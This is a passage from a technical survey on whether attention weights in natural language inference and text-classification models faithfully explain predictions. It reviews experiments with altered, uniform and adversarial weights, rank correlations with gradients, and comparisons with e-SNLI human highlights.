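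The tool is better than a printed figure at showing whether an example is typical, at least for changes to the input. For each of the roughly 10,000 pairs in the development set, it computes the share of synonym replacements that leave the predicted label unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that this share differed drastically between correct entailment predictions and the other two labels. They attribute this partly to the task, because a synonym that is slightly broader or narrower than the original word can break an entailment. Some of the replacements were also obscure words, so a changed label is not always the model's mistake. The tool has no such summary for changes to the attention weights, which the user makes one pair at a time.

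*Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a companion Python library that adds paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. Five PhD-level students with a background in language processing each tried the software for 30 minutes. Most thought it helped them refine their questions and spot possible problems with the model, although some felt it gave too little guidance to people who don't know the model well. One student who tried NLIZE found a pair with a bad alignment and a wrong label, corrected the alignment by hand, and got the same wrong label.

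## Testing whether the weights of a trained model track what it uses

NLIZE lets a user check one alignment in one sentence pair at a time. Researchers have to repeat a test over a whole dataset to find out how often the words with large weights matter to a model. Jain and Wallace (2019) did this in *Attention is not Explanation* for text classification, question answering and NLI, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations of predictions.

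Jain and Wallace assume that if weights are faithful, words with large weights should also score as important on other measures, and distributing the weight differently should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they argue, the altered map explains it as well as the original does. In one example, a model classifies a film review as negative and puts a large weight on "waste". An altered set of weights shifts the emphasis to "was", and the output is practically the same. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the words with large weights is misleading.

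### The model they tested on SNLI

For NLI, they compressed the hypothesis into a single vector $Q$. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) read the premise and produced a vector $h_t$ for each of its $T$ words. Each premise word then got a score, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and the model used the weighted average $h_\alpha$ to predict the label:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q), \qquad h_\alpha = \alpha_1 h_1 + \dots + \alpha_T h_T$$

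For "man runs outside" and "man sleeps", this model's attention map has three numbers, one for each premise word. No cell pairs "runs" with "sleeps", because the model has already merged the hypothesis words into $Q$. Jain and Wallace explicitly excluded models that attend from the words of each text to the words of the other, citing the decomposable attention model as an example. Their study, the best-known critique of attention as explanation, therefore does not cover the word-by-word maps that researchers usually draw for sentence pairs.

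Their model was also fairly weak. It labelled 78% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, less than the 80.9% that Rocktäschel and colleagues had reached without attention.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. For each sentence pair, they ranked the premise words by attention and by one of the other measures, and computed Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The value of $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

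| Importance measure | Encoder | Mean correlation with attention on SNLI | Sentence pairs with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | BiLSTM | 0.36 to 0.42 | 46 to 57% |
| Gradient | Averaging | 0.53 to 0.59 | 75 to 84% |
| Leave-one-out | BiLSTM | 0.43 to 0.44 | 59 to 61% |

The ranges cover the three labels. A $\tau$ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on the order of 70% of the word pairs, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. So the weights carry some information about importance, but an order of importance read off the map will often be wrong. Agreement also varies widely between sentence pairs, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

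The share of correlations that are significant depends heavily on the length of the text, which makes it less informative. For a premise of 14 words, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. On a set of film reviews averaging 179 words, the mean correlation with gradients was 0.37, no stronger than on SNLI, but nearly all of the individual correlations were significant.

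The averaging encoder is a simpler network that passes each word's vector through one layer without looking at its neighbours. Its higher correlation suggests that attention is easier to interpret when the vectors do not mix in context, but part of the difference comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so that the gradient of an output score $S$ with respect to word $t$'s input $x_t$ is

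$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{s} \alpha_s \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_\alpha}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging encoder, word $t$ affects only its own vector, so only the term with $s = t$ remains, and it contains the weight $\alpha_t$. A word with a tiny weight must then have a tiny gradient, so some agreement between weights and gradients is guaranteed by the architecture. In a BiLSTM, each word affects the vectors at all positions, so a word with a tiny weight can still have a large gradient through the terms that contain other words' weights.

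Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they concede that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. For comparison, they measure how well gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other. Averaged over their datasets, this correlation is 0.2 to 0.25 higher than the correlation of either measure with the BiLSTM's attention. The only exception is SNLI, the one sentence-pair classification task in the study. Low agreement with the two measures on SNLI is therefore weak evidence against attention in particular, because they do not agree especially well with each other there either.

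Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) later argued in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They compared attention with five newer methods for scoring input words. Attention did not correlate strongly with any of them, but on a transformer none of the methods correlated strongly with one another. If several methods all disagree, at most one can have the right ranking, and the correlations don't show which.

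### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test whether different attention weights would change the prediction, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights among the words. They did this 100 times per example and recorded the median change in the output, measured as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities. For example, if the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction go from (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) to (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), the distance is 0.20.

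In many examples, one word had a large weight, yet shuffling the weights barely changed the output. Jain and Wallace show the SNLI results as a plot without a summary number, so it's hard to say how common this was for sentence pairs. The only clear exception they discuss is a medical task. When a model concluded from a patient's records that the patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, probably because a few words were decisive.

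Shuffling produces arbitrary weights, whereas in a second experiment Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differ most from the model's own while leaving the output almost unchanged. They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets weight entirely different words. For text classification, they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01. They frequently found weights near the maximum distance. They report that every dataset, including SNLI, has many cases in which a word has a high weight but a quite different set of weights gives effectively the same output.

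In an SNLI example, the hypothesis is "a man is running on foot", and the premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding up his bike. The original and adversarial attention weights produce different heatmaps of the premise, but the output changes by only 0.002.

One explanation for this insensitivity is that a BiLSTM produces similar vectors for all the words in a sentence. Suppose a simplified model only decides whether a pair is a contradiction, and its score is a weighted average of the premise words' contributions. In the table below, one encoder keeps the words' vectors distinct, and the other spreads information about the whole sentence over all positions. The original weights are 0.09 for "man", 0.67 for "runs" and 0.24 for "outside", and the altered weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

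| Encoder | Contributions of "man", "runs", "outside" | Probability of contradiction, original weights | Probability, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps words apart | 0, 2, 1 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Spreads information | 1.5, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The figures are invented, but *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports measurements that support the same conclusion. It measures conicity, the average cosine similarity between each word's vector and the mean of all the vectors, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction. An ordinary LSTM had a conicity of 0.56 on SNLI and 0.59 on QQP, a collection of Quora question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. The values for random vectors were 0.27 and 0.30. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) explains that similar vectors give similar averages even after the weights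 have been shuffled.

If this is the cause, a different encoder should help. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* introduces a training penalty for similar vectors, which lowered conicity on SNLI from 0.56 to 0.12 and accuracy from 78.2% to 77.0%. The paper concludes that the resulting model's attention explains its predictions more faithfully. Jain and Wallace's finding still holds for the ordinary model, where the weights matter little. But it applies to attention on top of a certain kind of encoder, and their own results were better with the averaging encoder.

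This also gives some idea of what to expect from models with co-attention. ESIM runs a bidirectional LSTM before the attention step, so its word vectors may be similar in the same way. The basic decomposable attention model has no such encoder and is closer to the averaging network. Both models would still need to be tested directly, because they compare each word with its counterpart before they combine anything, whereas Jain and Wallace's model only computes an average.

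Nearly identical weights can also accompany different outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, the average attention weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.012 if the model complied and 0.011 if it didn't. The paper treats attention weights as a signal of where information is routed, but this doesn't establish how the model uses that information.

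### Can weights be separated from the model that learned them?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the link to the model that made them a candidate explanation. Jain and Wallace found a separate set of adversarial weights for each example but did not show that any trained model would produce such weights.

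Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the search was easy because a yes-or-no classifier outputs a single number, while a film review of 179 words has 179 weights that can be adjusted to reproduce it. The same reasoning applies to NLI. The weights on a 14-word premise must sum to 1, so 13 of them can vary freely, and the probabilities of three labels likewise have two free values. If the output layer is linear, one can change the weights in 11 independent directions without changing the prediction. Alternative weights are therefore certain to exist, and only their distance from the original ones is informative. Co-attention has even more free values, with 202 across its two sets of weights for a 14-word premise and an 8-word hypothesis.

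Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the assumption that a prediction has only one explanation. In their view, attention provides one explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false. This reply defends the plausibility of attention as an explanation better than its faithfulness. They themselves grant that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not show how it gets from the input to the output.

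They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained a model that gives every word the same weight. If it does as well as the original, attention was not needed and cannot explain much. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) dropped by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task, it dropped from 0.775 to 0.706.
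- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much weights vary without any adversary. On short film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they varied a lot, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable.
- **Weights as a guide.** They took the weights from a trained LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word without context. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with uniform weights. The LSTM's weights were therefore useful outside the model that had produced them.
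- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while using different weights on the whole dataset.

With $\hat y_a$ and $\alpha_a$ for the adversary's predictions and weights, and $\hat y_b$ and $\alpha_b$ for those of the original model, the adversary minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the total variation distance, KL is a measure of how far the two sets of weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards divergence.

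The results support both sides. On the long film reviews, the adversary matched the original model's F1 score at a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41. At a divergence of 0.69, which is practically the maximum, it still scored 0.888, against 0.902 for the original. Trained models can therefore make almost the same predictions with completely different weights, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, but find that searching separately for each example had made it look considerably easier than it is. When they used an adversary's weights to guide the simple network, the score on the film reviews fell to 0.700, well below the score with uniform weights. The ordinary weights seem to identify words that are informative in themselves, whereas the adversary's weights are of little use without its own word vectors.

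Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found it hard to draw conclusions from the trained adversary. It learns to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which may push it towards similar attention weights. A large distance between the two models' weights doesn't show whether the adversary's weights highlight irrelevant words or a different set of good reasons for the prediction. They also cite evidence that developers can train a model to keep its attention off chosen words without losing accuracy, and so mislead readers about what the model relies on.

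None of these experiments used sentence pairs. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only six yes-or-no tasks on single texts and named NLI as a topic for future work. In AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warn against a one-size-fits-all view of attention and encourage researchers to run the tests on their own task. The closest evidence on whether attention is needed for NLI is the comparison by Rocktäschel and colleagues, in which word-by-word attention added 2.6 percentage points of accuracy on SNLI. By that measure, most of the accuracy does not depend on attention.

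### Erasing weights instead of words

Deleting a word changes the input to the whole network, so the result depends on the encoder as well as on attention. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) isolated the attention step by setting selected attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1, while leaving the text and its encoded vectors unchanged. This test is easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's, because the weights only have to identify which encoded vectors matter, not which words in the text do.

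They began by comparing the effect of erasing the largest weight in each example with that of erasing a random one. Erasing the largest weight nearly always changed the output at least as much, and the exceptions were mostly close to ties. But the difference was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In models with attention over the sentences of a document, erasing the largest weight but not the random one changed the predicted label in 8 to 12% of the test documents. In 84 to 90%, neither erasure changed it.

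Removing one sentence can leave the label unchanged because other sentences contain the same evidence. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased weights one after another, from the largest down, until the label changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. They compared attention with a random order and with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. Attention usually beat the random order, but the gradient often needed fewer erasures than attention. In every model with an encoder, the documents on which the gradient needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Attention therefore often doesn't give the best ranking, though the gradient may not either.

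In many cases, the label changed only after most of the weights had been removed, including the very small ones that would be almost invisible on a heatmap. Labels changed much sooner when the encoder used only a few neighbouring words instead of the whole text, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without one, attention identified the important vectors about as well as the gradient, or better. This fits the explanation that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions, so the weight on a position gives little information about the word there.

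Each input in Serrano and Smith's four datasets is a single text, with five or ten possible labels. The documents average between 73 and 395 words, which leaves far more room for repeated evidence than a 14-word SNLI premise. Late label changes may therefore be less common for sentence pairs. The method is easy to apply to sentence pairs, and NLIZE already applies it to single cells of a co-attention matrix. A systematic version of the green jacket example would repeat this for every pair in the dataset and compare the effect of the largest cells with that of random ones.

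### Weights cannot be negative

Even a map that ranks the words correctly by importance doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the predicted label, because attention weights are never negative. In the worked example with "man runs outside" and "man sleeps", the shared word "man" receives the most weight overall, so it is the darkest word on the map. If a model treats shared words as evidence for entailment, then "man" counts against its prediction of contradiction.

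*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022; not the group that built NLIZE) measures how often this happens. For each example, the test removes the word whose explanation score is largest in absolute value and computes the change in the predicted label's probability, as in the comprehensiveness test. The explanation violates faithfulness if the score is positive and the probability rises, or if the score is negative and the probability falls. Attention weights are always positive, so a violation occurs whenever removing the most attended word raises the probability. The paper averages the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

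They tested LSTM and convolutional models on several tasks, including SNLI and QQP. On average, the most attended word counted against the prediction in 31% of cases. The figure was 43% with random scores and 7% when they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative. These averages also include single texts and questions about images, and the SNLI results appear only as a plot, so the 31% is not an estimate for sentence pairs.

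Liu and colleagues attribute the violations largely to the missing sign, but their own breakdown suggests that this is only part of the reason. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, multiplying the weights by only the sign of the gradient reduced violations from 31% to 16%, while multiplying by only the gradient's size, which leaves all scores non-negative, reduced them to 15%. On news articles, the sign reduced violations from 28% to 18%, and the size reduced them to 7%. Since scores without a sign can also do much better than raw attention, some of the violations must come from attention putting its largest weight on the wrong word.

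Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not reliably detect the problem. Liu and colleagues grouped examples by how often the explanation violated the sign test, and scores on the older tests were similar across the groups. They suspect this is because the older tests remove or keep many words at a time, so one word with the wrong sign hardly affects the total.

The lack of a sign in attention weights is a particular drawback in NLI, which has three labels. A word pair such as "runs" and "sleeps" may count for contradiction, count against entailment and hardly affect neutral. The network computes its attention weights before it scores the labels, so there is only one map for all three. Gradients and attention saliency can be computed for each label separately, but Ghaeini and colleagues removed the sign from attention saliency by taking the absolute value.

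## Comparing sentence pairs with single texts when attention is altered

Most of the evidence that a model can keep its predictions when its attention weights change comes from single texts such as film reviews. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue that this evidence doesn't apply to sentence pairs. They hold that attention weights explain little when a model classifies one text but reflect its reasoning when it compares two. They offer a short proof and experiments in which fixing the weights lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point on film-review sentences and by more than 40 points on SNLI.

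### Attention as a gate

Their single-text model follows Jain and Wallace. A recurrent network produces a vector $h_i$ for each word, and the attention layer turns these vectors into weights:

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top c)}$$

The parameters $W$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for every text, so a word's score before the softmax depends only on its own vector. The proof compares this with a gate, a component that multiplies each part of its input by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the same input:

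$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here $X$ contains the word vectors and $\sigma$ maps the scores into the range from 0 to 1. Now let $f$ leave $X$ unchanged, let $g(X)$ be $c^\top \tanh(WX + b)$, and replace $\sigma$ with the softmax. The gate then outputs $\alpha_i h_i$ for each word, which is exactly the term that attention sums over words. Single-text attention is therefore a gate that gives some words more weight than others.

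In the pair model, as in Jain and Wallace's NLI model, a premise word's score also depends on a vector for the hypothesis. The gate formula takes only one input, so the pair model's attention can't be reduced to a gate. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that single-text weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so do not reflect the reasons for a prediction.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If a gate blocked every word of a film review except "waste", that would explain a good deal about a negative prediction. One could also call the pair version a gate whose setting depends on another sentence. The proof does show that the weights in the single-text model depend only on vectors that are already in the average, while those in the pair model depend on a sentence that may not reach the classifier in any other form.

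### Uniform, random and permuted weights

Vashishth and colleagues altered the weights in three ways. Uniform weights give each of the $T$ words a weight of $1/T$. Random weights are drawn between 0 and 1 and rescaled to sum to 1. Permuted weights are the model's own weights, reassigned to the words at random. They applied uniform and random weights either during both training and inference, which lets the rest of the network adapt, or only at inference, after normal training. They permuted weights only at inference, because their software did not support training with permuted weights.

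The table gives the normal model's accuracy and the change in percentage points. MultiNLI is an NLI corpus with text from several genres, and bAbI consists of questions about very short artificial stories.

| Dataset | Input | Normal accuracy | Uniform, training and inference | Uniform, inference only | Permuted, inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | Single text | 83.4% | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
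| IMDB (long film reviews) | Single text | 90.7% | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | Single text | 96.4% | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | Single text | 66.7% | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | Pair | 75.7% | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | Pair | 61.1% | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| bAbI, easiest task | Pair | 96.1% | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |

Random weights had almost the same effect as uniform ones, lowering performance on SNLI by 41.6 points when used throughout. In machine translation, using uniform weights throughout also lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.3 to 20.9 on one English-German dataset.

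On IMDB and Yelp, uniform weights noticeably hurt performance only when they are imposed on a network trained with other weights. Nearly all of the loss disappears when the network can adapt to them through training, so the learned weights were not necessary. On SNLI, adapting recovers only about one of the 43 points lost, so uniform weights must remove something that training can't replace.

The permutation result also qualifies what Jain and Wallace reported. They emphasised examples in which shuffling barely changed the output, and their pair model has nearly the same design. But here accuracy fell by 41.0 points, so at least 41% of the SNLI test pairs went from a correct label to a wrong one. SNLI may contain examples that shuffling barely affects, but they can't be typical for this model.

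### Why accuracy on SNLI falls to one third

With uniform attention weights, the model's accuracy falls by 41.8 points, from 75.7% to 33.9%. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, and always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%, according to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. So the model does no better than one that has learned nothing, which is surprising even if attention is very important.

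This follows from the paper's equations, in which the classifier's only input is $h_\alpha$, the weighted sum of the premise vectors. A separate network computes these vectors from the premise alone, so the hypothesis affects $h_\alpha$ only through the weights. When every weight is fixed at $1/T$, $h_\alpha$ is the plain average of the premise vectors, and the model has to label the pair without any information about the hypothesis.

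The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is paired with three hypotheses, about animals outdoors, pets on a couch and puppies chasing a stick. With uniform weights, the classifier gets the same vector for all three pairs and must output the same label, which is correct for only one of them. The crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so the same happens throughout the corpus, apart from small imbalances in the test set. Training therefore can't raise the accuracy much above one third.

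Vashishth and colleagues do not link to any code, so this analysis is based on their published equations, not the program they ran. Their other results are consistent with it. On MultiNLI, accuracy with uniform weights is 34.5%, again close to the share of the most common label, about 35%. On the bAbI task, accuracy with uniform weights is 51.7%, presumably because a story without its question still narrows down the possible answers.

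The model with uniform weights also lost the shortcuts in the data that let a model predict labels from the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* reports that a model can get about 67% of the SNLI labels and about 53% of the MultiNLI labels right this way. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 64% on SNLI for naive Bayes, a basic word-counting method, and 72% for BERT. If the hypothesis had reached the classifier by any other route, accuracy should therefore have stayed well above one third.

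Vashishth and colleagues also tested a variant based on the model by Rocktäschel and colleagues, in which the hypothesis network starts from the final state of the premise network. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% to the same 33.9%. The original model also passes the last hypothesis vector directly to the classifier. With that connection, the variant should have kept most of its accuracy under uniform weights, so it seems to lack one. The paper describes how the variant encodes the sentences and computes the weights, but it does not mention a direct connection from the hypothesis to the classifier.

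### When the hypothesis has another route

Testing whether sentence pairs as such make attention necessary requires a model whose classifier receives both sentences regardless of the attention weights. The original model by Rocktäschel and colleagues has this property, and word-by-word attention raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 83.5%. This gain of 2.6 points is useful but small compared with 41.8 points.

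Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared learned and uniform attention weights on sentence-pair and single-text tasks in *Order in the Court*, a forerunner of their paper on rank correlation. Their BiLSTM model applies attention to each sentence separately, which gives two averages, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The classifier receives both averages, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. They ran the same comparison on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

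| Dataset | Input | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | DistilBERT, learned weights | DistilBERT, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Single text | 82.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| IMDB | Single text | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.0% | 87.9% |
| Quora questions | Pair | 83.0% | 82.9% | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| SNLI | Pair | 80.7% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 77.0% |
| MultiNLI | Pair | 66.7% | 65.9% | 77.9% | 59.9% |

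A task doesn't require learned attention just because it involves sentence pairs. Replacing the BiLSTM's learned attention weights with uniform ones lowers its score by 0.3 points on SNLI, the same drop as on the film-review sentences of SST-2. With uniform weights, the BiLSTM still scores 80.4% on SNLI, higher than the 75.7% that Vashishth and colleagues' pair model scores with learned weights.

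The BiLSTM has no attention weights between the two sentences, so we can't infer from its result how much such weights matter. DistilBERT does have them, and the two kinds of task differ again. Uniform weights lower its score by 10.1 points on SNLI and 18.0 on MultiNLI, but by only 1.9 on SST-2 and 1.1 on IMDB. They don't hide the hypothesis, because every token still averages over both sentences. Some of the loss may come from discarding what DistilBERT learned in pretraining with ordinary weights, but that would apply to SST-2 and IMDB too.

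Some evidence supports the idea that models depend more on attention when they have to relate two sentences, but the difference between tasks is not clear-cut. When Vashishth and colleagues permuted the weights in more and more layers of BERT, accuracy dropped substantially on single texts as well. Their explanation is that their gating argument does not apply to BERT, because its attention weights are always computed with respect to some other token.

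The fall to chance accuracy on SNLI supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. In its pair design, the attention weights carry information the model needs, because they are the only path from the hypothesis to the label.

### Removing the largest weight

Uniform weights replace the whole map at once. Vashishth and colleagues also ran a more selective test, adapted from Serrano and Smith, in which they removed either the largest weight or a random one. With $p$ for the original prediction, and $q_{\max}$ and $q_r$ for the predictions after the two removals, they computed

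$$\Delta \text{JS} = \text{JS}(p, q_{\max}) - \text{JS}(p, q_r)$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A positive value means that removing the largest weight changed the prediction more. For single texts, the difference was small even when the two weights were far apart. For pairs and translation, it was substantial. The results appear only as plots, without summary numbers.

This is better evidence that the size of a weight matters, but part of the effect is simple arithmetic. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, as Serrano and Smith did, removing word $i$ moves the average by

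$$h_\alpha' - h_\alpha = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(h_\alpha - h_i)$$

The fraction is 2.03 for a weight of 0.67 and 0.10 for a weight of 0.09. If two word vectors are equally far from the average, removing the one with the larger weight moves the average about twenty times as far. Removing a heavily weighted word therefore tends to have a large effect on any model whose output is sensitive to the average. The pair model has to be sensitive to it, because the average is its only information about the hypothesis. The test doesn't show whether the meaning of the removed word had anything to do with the label.

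### Reading 200 maps per task

Finally, Vashishth and colleagues had annotators judge attention maps from one single-text task, IMDB, and one pair task, bAbI. The annotators saw no NLI maps. For each task, they saw a mix of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with permuted weights, and decided whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.84 and 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

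| Task | Weights | Top words judged relevant | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Original | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB | Permuted | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI | Original | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI | Permuted | 22% | 24% |

When altering the attention weights made the map meaningless, the model usually still gave the right answer on IMDB but usually gave a wrong one on bAbI. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the reasoning behind the output in pair tasks. On IMDB, they found that the original weights were often highest on both positive and negative sentiment words. In one review, which called a film great but added that it was "too bad" it hadn't come out on home video, the three words with the most weight were "great", "too" and "bad".

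The annotators could judge only whether the words looked relevant, so their judgments tested plausibility. Accuracy on bAbI dropped, again as one would expect if permuting the weights garbles the question.

The bAbI result is also unlikely to extend to NLI. A typical bAbI story contains the sentence "Sandra went to the garden" and is followed by the question "Where is Sandra?" The answer, "garden", is a word in the story, so the easiest solution is for the model to put most of its attention weight on that word and for the classifier to recover it from the weighted average. A person will find such a map sensible, and it probably is close to how the model gets the answer. In NLI, the answer is a label such as "contradiction", so the premise contains no answer word for the model to attend to.

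### Weights as a code

In the example of the dogs running in the field and the pets sitting on the couch, the SNLI model's classifier receives a weighted combination of premise vectors and never receives the word "sitting". The model therefore has to detect the conflict between "running" and "sitting" while computing the attention weights, and only the weights can carry that result to the classifier. In the decomposable attention model and ESIM, the weights instead select a counterpart for each word, and a later layer compares the two.

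The pattern of attention weights can itself pass information about the label to a model's later layers. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. In their extreme example, a model puts its weight on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever the words mean, so the later layers can classify the text from the position of the weight alone.

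They demonstrated the effect on IMDB reviews. Their model computed attention weights from the whole review but could assign them only to the first five words and four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", added to every review. If attention marked informative words, the four tokens should have received almost nothing. When the model summed the weighted vectors, "A" received 68.0% of the weight in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where "B", "C" and "D" together received 93.4%. With a more complex network after the attention step, the added tokens received 17.0% of the weight in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones. These figures are for the training data because the aim was to show how the model fits it.

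The setup resembles the SNLI model because most of each review, like the hypothesis, could influence the label only through the attention weights. An SNLI model could in principle put its weight near the start of the premise to signal entailment and near the end to signal contradiction, because LSTM vectors contain traces of a word's position that survive averaging. Permuting such weights or making them uniform would ruin the predictions. The model would look as dependent on attention as the one Vashishth and colleagues tested, but the darkest word on its heatmap would have no connection with the reason for the label. They did not check whether their SNLI model does anything like this.

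There is some evidence that models of this design put weight on tokens that can't be reasons for a prediction. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* used nearly the same pair model on Quora questions and found that punctuation marks received 23.0% of the attention weight, although they made up 11.6% of the tokens. The paper suggests that the vector at a punctuation mark may summarise the words around it. In that case the weight may be useful to the model, but a heatmap that shades a question mark doesn't show which words made the questions duplicates.

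Bai and colleagues propose preventing such codes by training the rest of the network with random attention weights, then freezing it and training only the attention layer. Random weights encode nothing about the input, so the later layers can't learn to decode them. This remedy would fail at the first step for the pair model of Vashishth and colleagues, because random weights also remove the hypothesis. When they trained the model with random weights, it reached only 34.1% on SNLI. The remedy requires a classifier that receives the hypothesis directly, as in models with co-attention. A code is less necessary in these models to begin with, and their weights did well when Jiang and colleagues tested them as explanations.

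## Comparing attention maps with the words people highlight

Researchers can compare an attention map with the words that people mark as reasons for the correct label. This measures plausibility, or how closely the map matches people's choices, whether or not the model relied on those words. For NLI, they usually use the highlighted words in e-SNLI, and the results depend a good deal on how its annotators chose them.

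### How the e-SNLI annotators chose words

Camburu and colleagues asked annotators to look for the "non-obvious elements" behind the label and to ignore words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. In one pair, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". The non-obvious step is from leaning over the truck to touching it, so an annotator who follows the instruction will highlight "leans" and "touching" but not "man". Aligning "man" with "man" is correct for a co-attention model, but it makes the model's map agree less with the highlights.

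The annotators then wrote an explanation that had to contain at least half of the highlighted words. For entailment pairs, the explanation had to justify every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise. For contradiction and neutral pairs, a single element was enough. If a pair contains two conflicts and the annotator mentions only one, an attention map that shades the other gets no credit.

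Some pairs don't fit the instructions. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* reports that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailment pairs. These pairs have no new words to highlight, but annotators still had to mark at least one word in the premise. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations and found error rates of 19.6% for entailment, 7.3% for neutral pairs and 9.4% for contradictions. They attribute the higher rate for entailment partly to hypotheses that nearly repeat a piece of the premise.

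The rule for neutral pairs causes a different problem because it let annotators highlight words only in the hypothesis. One premise describes a child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis mentions a young mother and her daughter. The annotator explained that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother, but could not highlight "child" or "woman" in the premise.

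### One weight per word against the highlights

In 2021, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot compared these highlights with the attention of a BiLSTM (*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, 2025). They report that annotators highlighted 18% of the words, or about four in a typical pair of 22 tokens. In the test set, 73% of the highlighted words are nouns, verbs or adjectives.

Their model encodes both sentences with the same BiLSTM. It then compares each word vector $h_i$ of one sentence with the final vector $\bar h$ of the other sentence:

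$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(h_i^\top \bar h)}{\sum_k \exp(h_k^\top \bar h)}$$

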